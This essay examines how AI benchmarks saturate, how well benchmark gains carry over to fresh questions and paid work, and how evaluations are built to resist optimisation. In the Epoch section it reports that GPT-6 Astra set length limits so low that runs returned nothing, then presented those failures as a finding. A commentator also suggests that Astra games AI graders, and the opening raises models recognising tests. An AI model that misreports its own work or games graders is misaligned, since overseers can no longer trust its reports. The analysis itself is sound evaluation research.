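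Evaluation awareness complicates even this kind of measure. More capable models are better at recognising tests, so their safety scores may change with capability even if their behaviour in real use stays the same. A benchmark whose scores did not correlate with capability in one generation of models could therefore do so in the next.

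## How benchmarks saturate

Even a benchmark without leaked answers, faulty graders or loopholes can stop being useful for comparing the best models, because they may all end up answering nearly every question correctly. Scores then stop rising, even if the models are still improving.

### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score the benchmark allows. That maximum can be below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. If the best models' scores cluster well below the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated.

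Stagnation can end when someone finds a better technique. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles on which scores stayed low until a new kind of model did much better. Evaluators often struggle to tell in advance whether scores have stagnated or reached a ceiling, because they rarely know where the ceiling is. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, only an audit revealed that faulty tests explained many of the remaining failures.

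*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (ieddeveci, 2026) uses a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once a model scores at least 80%. Of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used, 27 met this standard. The rule is easy to apply, but it ignores whether the benchmark can still separate models. If one model scores 82% and another 95%, the benchmark still separates them well, but the rule counts it as saturated.

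### Small gaps and flat curves

People can easily mistake a small difference near the ceiling for progress. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.2 points higher than xAI's Grok 4, a difference of one problem. First and fifth place were five problems apart, which is about 1.4 standard errors if the scores are independent, too little to be confident that the models differ.

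Mistakes in the answer key make such gains even harder to interpret. Suppose the key to a 500-question test is wrong on 15 questions. Someone who answers every question correctly scores 97%. A model that scores 99% must have matched at least 10 of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it saw them in training.

It is also a mistake to assume that models have stopped improving because their scores have. In a simple model of a test, the score depends on the difference between a system's ability, a, and the test's difficulty, d:

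score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

When ability a equals difficulty d, raising ability by one unit takes the score from 50% to 73%. When a is three units above d, the same improvement takes the score only from 95% to 98%. A graph of the scores would therefore flatten even if ability kept rising at a constant rate.

By 2025, models had almost no room left to improve on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites two later advances in mathematics: AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

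Even a long flat stretch below the ceiling is weak evidence that progress has ended. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results on 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language processing. They had enough data on 654 of these to study how the record score changed over time. Some benchmarks use several metrics, so this gave 1,079 curves, which an algorithm sorted by shape:

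| Typical shape | Number of curves |
|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 |
| Early growth, then little change | 378 |
| Little change, then a sharp rise | 241 |

Of the 619 curves with a marked flat stretch, 39% rose sharply after it. Some of the others had reached their ceiling, and some may have risen after the data ended in 2022.

A curve can also go flat because researchers lose interest in the benchmark. ieddeveci found that companies often stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. Missing data can also flatten a curve. Ott and colleagues took their data from the website Papers With Code and estimated, from a sample of 20 data sets, that it held only about a third of record results.

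### From ImageNet to Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers have repeatedly moved to harder benchmarks as models mastered the old ones. ImageNet's annual competition, which began in 2010, counted a photograph as correctly labelled if the right label was among a system's five guesses. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE each combined several tests of language understanding into one score. GPQA Diamond, which came after the multiple-choice test MMLU, has graduate-level science questions. Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, has 2,500 very hard questions from more than 100 subjects.

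| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet competition | 72% (2010) | 98% (2017) |
| GLUE | About 70 (2018) | 88.4 (July 2019) |
| SuperGLUE | 71.5 (2019) | 90.3 (January 2021) |
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | Over 90% (by January 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (2023) | 87.7% (2025) |
| HLE | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) |

The later scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE were slightly above the human baselines of 87.1 and 89.8. The ImageNet competition ended in 2017, but researchers kept using its photographs with a stricter rule that counts only a model's first guess. The stricter rule left room for improvement, and Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of steady growth.

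ieddeveci writes that benchmarks are saturating at an unprecedented rate. Of the 25 benchmarks on which no model had reached 80%, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025. But designers usually choose tasks that current models fail, so one would expect the newest benchmarks to have the lowest scores even if the rate of progress had never changed. The table shows no steady acceleration either. Models overtook the human baseline on GLUE in little more than a year, whereas they took over three years to pass 90% on MMLU. Six famous benchmarks are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

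HLE scores have risen the most dramatically. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported 8% for OpenAI's o1 and suggested that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. That forecast was slightly too optimistic, as the record was still 48.4% on 12 February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives the November score as 74.2%.

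The rise of 66 points is real progress on these questions, but it combines several changes. The 74.2% was scored with tools, and the 8% apparently without them. The questions also changed slightly. In April 2025 the developers removed errors that the public had found and questions whose answers were easy to look up, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). Scale AI says that models scored about the same on both versions, so this change probably matters little.

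The developers' selection method also lowered the first score. They tried each submission on existing models and rejected any that the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and experts and the developers chose the final set from these. In a hypothetical case where one of these models reliably answers 60% of the submitted questions and never gets the others right, the filter removes every question the model can answer, so the model scores 0% on the finished test. The 8% score therefore doesn't mean that the models of early 2025 could answer only 8% of what experts might ask, and the rise to 74% doesn't mean that their knowledge increased ninefold.

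HLE is not yet saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition. Anthropic's page gives scores with tools for four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 (67.7%), Claude Fable 5.1 (65.6%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (57.2%). The first and last of the four are 17 points apart, far more than chance would produce with 2,500 questions.

Small gaps can be noise even on a test with so much room left. Scale AI therefore ranks one model above another only if their 95% intervals don't overlap. For two models that score around 68% on all 2,500 questions, this requires a gap of about 3.7 points. The rule is stricter than necessary, since a direct test of the difference would require about 2.6 points. The 2.1-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is too small by either standard.

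Organisations that combine many benchmarks into one index must decide when to drop a saturated one. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because the benchmark was saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). HLE still had a weight of 10% that month (Artificial Analysis). The current version of the index replaces HLE with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

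Scores from before and after such a replacement can't be compared directly. VentureBeat reported that when Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests in version 4 of its index, the top score fell from 73 to 50 or below. Plotting both versions as a single line would wrongly suggest that the models had become less capable.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues devised an index to compare saturation across benchmarks. It depends on the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, written as fractions:

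R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here m is the effective number of questions, and the denominator is the standard error of the gap between the two scores. The index is 1 if the models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very low" below 0.01, "low" from 0.01, "moderate" from 0.3, "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

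They set m to the square root of the actual number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on a test with 400 questions. Then m is 20, the standard error is 10.3 points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which is high. If the test had 10,000 questions and the scores were the same, m would be 100, R would be 0.87 and the index would be 0.47, which is moderate.

The square root greatly affects the index. The usual formula for the standard error would use all 400 questions, which reduces the error to 2.3 points, raises R to 1.74 and lowers the index to 0.05. With all 10,000 questions, the gap is 8.7 standard errors, which leaves almost no doubt that the two models differ on the test, but the benchmark would still count as moderately saturated under the published index.

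Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had extremely small errors. There is good reason to assume larger errors than the usual formula gives, because it leaves out variation from random seeds and test settings. But that variation has no particular connection with the square root of the number of questions.

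The next table compares the two approaches on five benchmarks from the study. The last column recalculates R using every question.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published R | Published index | R with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
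| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| HLE | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

A gap is statistically significant at the usual 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. By the published figures, the gap between the first and fifth models is not significant on any of the five benchmarks, not even HLE, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as having strong discriminative power. If all the questions are counted, the gap is significant on three of the five, including LiveCodeBench, whose published saturation is high. The published R is probably too pessimistic, though this is partly offset because an index of 0.22 is labelled low.

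The index also has no separate term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in its place, so a benchmark counts as saturated whenever the models' scores are tightly clustered. LiveBench has the highest index of the five, although its top models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues suggest that it has stagnated.

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The best models therefore had similar scores on nearly half of the benchmarks, though they had not necessarily mastered those tasks. All 60 benchmarks are text-based, and most came from the evaluation reports of large AI developers, so the share could be quite different among less widely used benchmarks.

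Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depend on how they defined the index. They compared the standard version with one that uses the third-best model instead of the fifth-best, one that ignores the number of questions (m = 1) and one that uses all the questions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two versions put the benchmarks in the same order.

| Change to the index | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that keep their label |
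|---|---|---|
| Third-best model instead of fifth | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Ignore the number of questions | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Use all the questions | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order is fairly stable, so the index is useful for ranking benchmarks by saturation. The labels are much less reliable. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep the same label if the calculation uses all the questions. Akhtar and colleagues say that most changes are to a neighbouring label, but MATH-500 would drop from very high to low, with an index of 0.14. Using all the questions can only lower the index, so the count of 29 would be smaller, possibly by a lot.

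### What goes with saturation

The study also looked for features that saturated benchmarks share. Benchmark age and the number of questions were most consistently associated with the index in a statistical model that included all the features.

Saturation is only modestly associated with a benchmark's age. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to a fixed test, which narrows the differences between the models. The data are equally compatible with the older benchmarks simply being easy for today's models because people wrote them for weaker ones.

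Benchmarks with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. In the example above, the same two scores gave an index of 0.86 with 400 questions and 0.47 with 10,000. A larger test measures differences more precisely, but this only helps if the extra questions are hard enough that the best models get some of them wrong. METR's time horizon now has this problem because few of its tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models.

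Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones, but only four of their benchmarks were private, too few to rule out even a very large benefit from keeping tests private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%.

Keeping a benchmark private guards against leaked answers, but it can't stop several models from becoming good enough to answer nearly all of the questions. A private benchmark that saturates may therefore have worked as its designers intended.

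The evidence on answer format is somewhat better. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice, and the two groups were of similar age. This is a reason not to expect much from rewriting multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, but with groups this small, a difference of about 25 percentage points in the share saturated could still go undetected.

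Multilingual benchmarks were younger than English-only ones, averaging 33 months compared with 49, which may explain why they looked more resistant to saturation at first. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, perhaps because experts write harder questions or choose harder subjects.

All these comparisons are observational, so benchmarks that are private, large or expert-written may differ from the others in ways that explain the results. The leaderboards behind the scores were also often out of date. If developers stop testing new models on an old benchmark, its index can stay low because the leaderboard still mixes strong models with weak ones.

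### When a saturated benchmark is solved

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news. If a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined ability and the best models all score near its ceiling, they may have mastered the task. One way to check is to read the answers still marked wrong. If most of them are correct but don't match the answer key, the models have little left to learn from that test. Models that have mastered the task should also do equally well on new questions of the same kind. This second check matters for MATH-500, where Akhtar and colleagues record contamination as a known problem.

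A benchmark may look saturated even though models don't pass it consistently. Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models were correct on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they averaged only 85.8% (ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%) on a stricter measure that requires a model to succeed consistently across a family.

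Arithmetic explains much of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row in 89% of cases (0.97⁴). Over 20 steps that must all succeed, the figure falls to 54%. A 97% score may therefore be good enough for someone who asks single questions and checks the answers, but far too low for an agent that works through many steps unsupervised.

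The stricter measure also lets evaluators see further improvement on a test that otherwise looks saturated. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from prompts that depend on visual perception. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less on these prompts than on text and symbolic tasks.

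## How much of the measured progress holds up outside the benchmark

A benchmark gain is more convincing if it also appears on tasks developers weren't optimising for, such as newly written questions or paid work. How much of the gain carries over depends heavily on the task.

### New questions on old subjects

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. Every model scored lower on the new photographs than on the old ones, but their ranking stayed almost the same. The top model on the old photographs came third on the new ones, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, came 64th on both.

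Models can keep the same ranking on a fresh test even when much of their measured progress is illusory. Suppose three successive models score 60, 70 and 80 on a public test and 60, 65 and 70 on a fresh one. The order is the same, but the total gain is 10 points instead of 20. Preserved rankings are good evidence that no team overfitted much more than rivals with similar scores, which is enough for someone who only wants to choose the best model. Finding out how much of the progress was real requires comparing the gains on the two tests.

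As described earlier, the gains on ImageNet held up. They also held up on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, when Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it. Between an early neural network and the best model, accuracy rose by 9.9 points on the original images and 18.0 on the new ones. Overfitting should have been worse there than on ImageNet, because far more teams had the resources to work with such small images.

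That comparison overstates progress on the new test relative to the old one, because the best model already scored 98.4% on the old pictures and had almost no room to improve. Errors fell by a factor of seven on the old pictures, from 11.5% to 1.6%, and by a factor of five on the new ones, from 22.5% to 4.5%. By either measure, most of the progress carried over to the new pictures.

Recht and colleagues could not rule out that overfitting had raised every model's score by about the same amount, since that would change neither the rankings nor the gains. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) left much less room for this explanation. Recht's team had tried to match the difficulty of the old photographs by asking about ten paid workers per image whether it fitted its label, then choosing new images with a similar share of votes. With so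 few votes, an image's share can be well above or below its true average by chance. Suppose three quarters of the candidate images would convince 50% of all workers and the rest would convince 70%. Among the images that get exactly seven votes out of ten, the true average is only 59%, because many are 50% images that got extra votes by chance. The new test set will then contain more ambiguous pictures than its designers intended. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this kind of bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop, give or take 1.5, remained unexplained.

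Progress is harder to judge in language models because their training data may include the test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. They checked that the new set, GSM1k, was no harder. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Other people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

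The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests that they had memorised some of them. Even Phi-2, which dropped 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, keeping roughly nine tenths of its original score.

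Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' good results. The developers may have taken more care to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems regardless of what they were trained on. Mistral Large is evidence for the second explanation. It was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

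The GSM1k results are less reassuring about harder tests, because the best models already solved over 95% of GSM8K by mid-2024. That left few questions on which a leaked answer could have helped them.

Comparable tests of newer models are rarer. One, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, confirmed some of the gains from reinforcement learning but not others. In 2026 Epoch AI tested models on the video game Slay the Spire, in which players build a deck of cards and must plan far ahead. Within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Because the game is nearly ten years old and people have written a great deal about it, Epoch also tested models on a sequel released in 2026. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and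 35% in the sequel.

Astra's higher win rate in the sequel doesn't show that prior knowledge of the original was useless, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Human results allow a rough correction for the difference in difficulty. Top players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel, so their odds of winning are about 3.4 times as high in the sequel. The same multiplier would raise Astra's win rate from 17% to 41%. Its actual rate of 35% is a little lower, as one would expect if prior knowledge had helped it slightly in the original. However, the human figures are too approximate to support a firm conclusion.

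Another result suggests that the pace of progress depends on what developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on other measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, where a steady trend fitted best. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that situation. If that explains the difference, the acceleration came partly from developers shifting effort towards certain kinds of task. The models did get better at those tasks, but progress on other kinds of task would have sped up less.

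### Handing over real jobs

Epoch also tested whether AI could do the work of Epoch's staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, writing a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help. The score was the share of Epoch's requirements that the work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

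Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who trusted the report.

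A second round followed in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but when people graded the work by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard for employees on any task. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable had gained 17 points in a few weeks and Astra had not improved.

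A 17-point gap averaged over only 11 tasks is uncertain. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the average difference runs from about 4 to 30 points.

One possible reason for the gap is that Astra had learned to satisfy automatic graders. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is a commentator's impression, and some other tests of professional work favour Astra. OpenAI puts it 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, which gives partial credit for long assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI chose which results to advertise,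 and Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks. Still, Epoch's result is better evidence that models tied on an index can differ greatly on a particular job than that Astra's benchmark scores are inflated.

Epoch's results come from one small organisation. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

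That is a rise from about 6 projects to 99, far too large to be chance. But part of its size comes from the scoring rule, which gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough. Suppose each project has 20 independent requirements and the client accepts only work that meets them all. An agent that meets each requirement 83% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects (0.83²⁰), and one that meets each 95.7% of the time would complete about 41%. The same improvement would add about 13 points to a score that gave credit for each requirement met.

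In Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase, the share of requirements a model meets can be far higher than the share of tasks it fully completes. The benchmark simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model tested but fully completed only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Both scores are useful. Complete success matters to a client who must accept or reject the finished job, while someone who will correct the work anyway may care more about how much is left to fix.

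Benchmarks can also agree with results from real work. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had 169 points on Epoch's index in October, and both scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's table.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

If AI helps programmers as much as coding benchmarks suggest, more software should appear. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not keep pace either.

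One reading is that most of the extra code was worthless. But a gap of this size could also arise if all of it were good, because writing code is only part of producing software. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and test the result. If coding takes up a share f of the work and becomes k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / k).

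A 180% rise means k is 2.8. If coding had been 36% of the work, the formula gives 1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8), or about 1.3, which matches the 30% rise in releases. The figures alone therefore can't show whether the extra code was bad or people could not keep up with it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that the extra code was not much worse, since one would expect more reversals if it had been.

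This is only a partial check. Developers can meet a target for pull requests by splitting one change into two, so the doubling may overstate the extra work done. Companies also reverse only changes with serious and visible faults, so clumsy code and unused features usually stay. Low demand for the extra features would also fit the finding about downloads.

### Problems with no answer to leak

An open problem in mathematics is an unusually clean test because nobody knows the answer, so it can't have leaked. If the proof is written in Lean, a program checks every step, so a confident style doesn't help. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is far easier than checking a long proof.

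*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counts how many of the 100 open problems that mathematics papers mention most often have been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The most in any earlier year was four. One of the best known is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Claude and Levent Alpoge proved in November. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

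Unless counts like this start from a fixed list of problems, they mainly reflect which successes people hear about. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that earlier AI results were impressive but gave little idea of how many important problems AI could solve. OpenAI's release of October 2026 gives an approximate success rate of 9%, as its agents solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems they attempted, using on average the equivalent of three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model. OpenAI chose the problems and has not said which ones its agents failed to solve, so the 9% may not apply to open problems in general. Lean code accompanied 127 of the solutions, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

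Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. The 372 solutions include 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list. Even if some of the other manuscripts contain errors, it would take very many to change the overall picture.

Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved". Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that for some of these, people had only found or verified an older solution. An overlooked solution is much less likely for the 100 most-discussed problems, because experts would have noticed it.

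The count may also exaggerate the growth in ability because companies have spent heavily on running many agents in parallel, while most open problems had only a few human specialists working on them at any time. Some of the increase therefore comes from effort that nobody had made before. The proofs are still real, but 32 problems in six months is a poor measure of how much better a single model has become.

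Pretraining loss is evidence of a very different kind. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one piece at a time. For a text of N pieces, if the model gave the correct next piece a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Loss measures a model's prediction error, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The measurement uses the model before it is trained on tasks and rewards, so answer formats, judges' tastes and loopholes in a test environment can't affect it. In November 2026 OpenAI published several years of results for its models on its own code. METR calculated from them that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025, although the usual scaling laws imply a slowdown.

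This is good evidence that something changed in how well OpenAI's models learn, but not that they became more capable seven times as fast. Nobody can reliably calculate how much a lower loss improves useful abilities, and the relationship is probably not linear, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues. The figures also come from one company and one kind of text. If newer training data resembled OpenAI's code more closely than older data did, loss would fall faster on that code than on other text.

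### Do benchmarks overstate progress or understate it?

Some of this evidence fits Fodor's argument that benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to general ability. Two models that tied on an index of many benchmarks performed very differently on Epoch's tasks. Models that can answer most of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam still make elementary mistakes when planning an experiment. Epoch suggests that such weaknesses partly explain AI's limited economic impact so far, since a person must still find and fix what is wrong with work that meets 65% of the requirements.

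An unreliable measure can understate progress as well as overstate it. The share of freelance projects on which an AI's work was acceptable rose about sixteenfold between October 2025 and November 2026, and clients' standards did not fall over that period. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models have mainly become better at taking tests.

Epoch's index and METR's time horizon both show progress accelerating in 2024, and people often treat their agreement as confirmation. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that developers partly shape their models around benchmarks, so a shared measurement fault could produce the same acceleration in both. This objection is fair for 2024 but weaker for 2026, when the evidence includes mathematical proofs and pretraining loss, neither of which depends on benchmark scores.

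People who think benchmarks understate progress can point to graders that reject correct work and to tests on which the best models have reached the ceiling. Epoch's own test has a similar bias. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step. Removing a task once a model can do it keeps the test difficult, but the average score no longer includes the clearest case of progress.

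The two sides often describe different kinds of work. In Epoch's tests, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgement. Clearly defined tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks and use for training, because a program can check the answer. An index made up mostly of such tasks will tend to overstate progress in jobs that depend on judgement. In mathematics, where a program can check even a new proof, benchmark scores were more likely to understate what the models could do.

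## Evaluation methods designed to withstand optimisation

Open mathematical problems have no known answers that could leak, but to test most abilities, evaluators need questions that somebody can already answer. They also need a grader, which models can learn to exploit. No single design prevents every kind of false gain, so evaluators usually have to combine several.

### Fresh questions

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. An evaluator can count only the problems published after a model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised their solutions. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material and compares answers with known solutions, so a judge model's biases don't affect the score. Both are fairly easy to maintain because other people keep producing the source material.

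The main weakness of testing on fresh questions is that difficulty changes from one set to the next. Suppose an old model scores 60% on the spring questions and a new one scores 66% on the autumn questions. If the old model would have scored only 52% on the autumn questions, the real gain is 14 points, not 6. Running the old model on the autumn questions would reveal this, provided the model is still available. Fresh contest problems also share the old format, so they can't reveal whether a gain came from fitting that format.

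Dynabench, a project from 2021, tried to keep tests hard as well as fresh. People wrote questions while a current model tried to answer them, and the benchmark kept the ones the model got wrong. This delays saturation but ties the questions to one model's weaknesses. That model will score unfairly low, and a model with different weaknesses may answer the same questions easily.

Programs can also generate new questions, which Bean and colleagues mention as a way to keep a benchmark up to date. This costs almost nothing but works only for tasks that a program can both set and mark, such as long sums.

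### Unpublished problems from experts

Mathematicians set up First Proof in 2026 to test AI on research problems whose solutions they had found but not yet published. In February they posted a first batch of ten questions with encrypted answers and gave anyone a week to try them. *First Proof* (2026) calls this a preliminary effort, and the entries soon showed the need for stricter rules. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI thought at least six of its ten proofs were probably correct, but mathematicians quickly found possible gaps in at least one of the six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

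Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a second round of tests in which the organisers ran every system themselves. Contributors supplied problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages and promised not to work for AI companies during the project. Each system had 24 hours to attempt all ten problems once, without human help. Thirty mathematicians graded 39 anonymous solutions, with at least two reports on each. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

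The third batch, in October 2026, used ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct solutions for each:

| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
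| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Three of the systems used the same model, GPT-6 Astra, but solved four, seven and nine problems, so the scores measure whole systems, including the program around the model. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

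Ten problems are too few to estimate success rates precisely. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval would be roughly 60% to 98% for ProofCouncil and 40% to 89% for GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the batches because the problems and the scoring had changed. First Proof is strong evidence that AI can solve research problems it hasn't seen, but weak evidence of how fast AI is improving.

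Grading was also difficult. Referees in the second batch had to decide whether a flawed proof needed minor revisions, which counted as a pass, or major ones, which didn't. The organisers told referees who were unsure to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the problem without anyone checking the result. AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. In an article from the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as a main finding.

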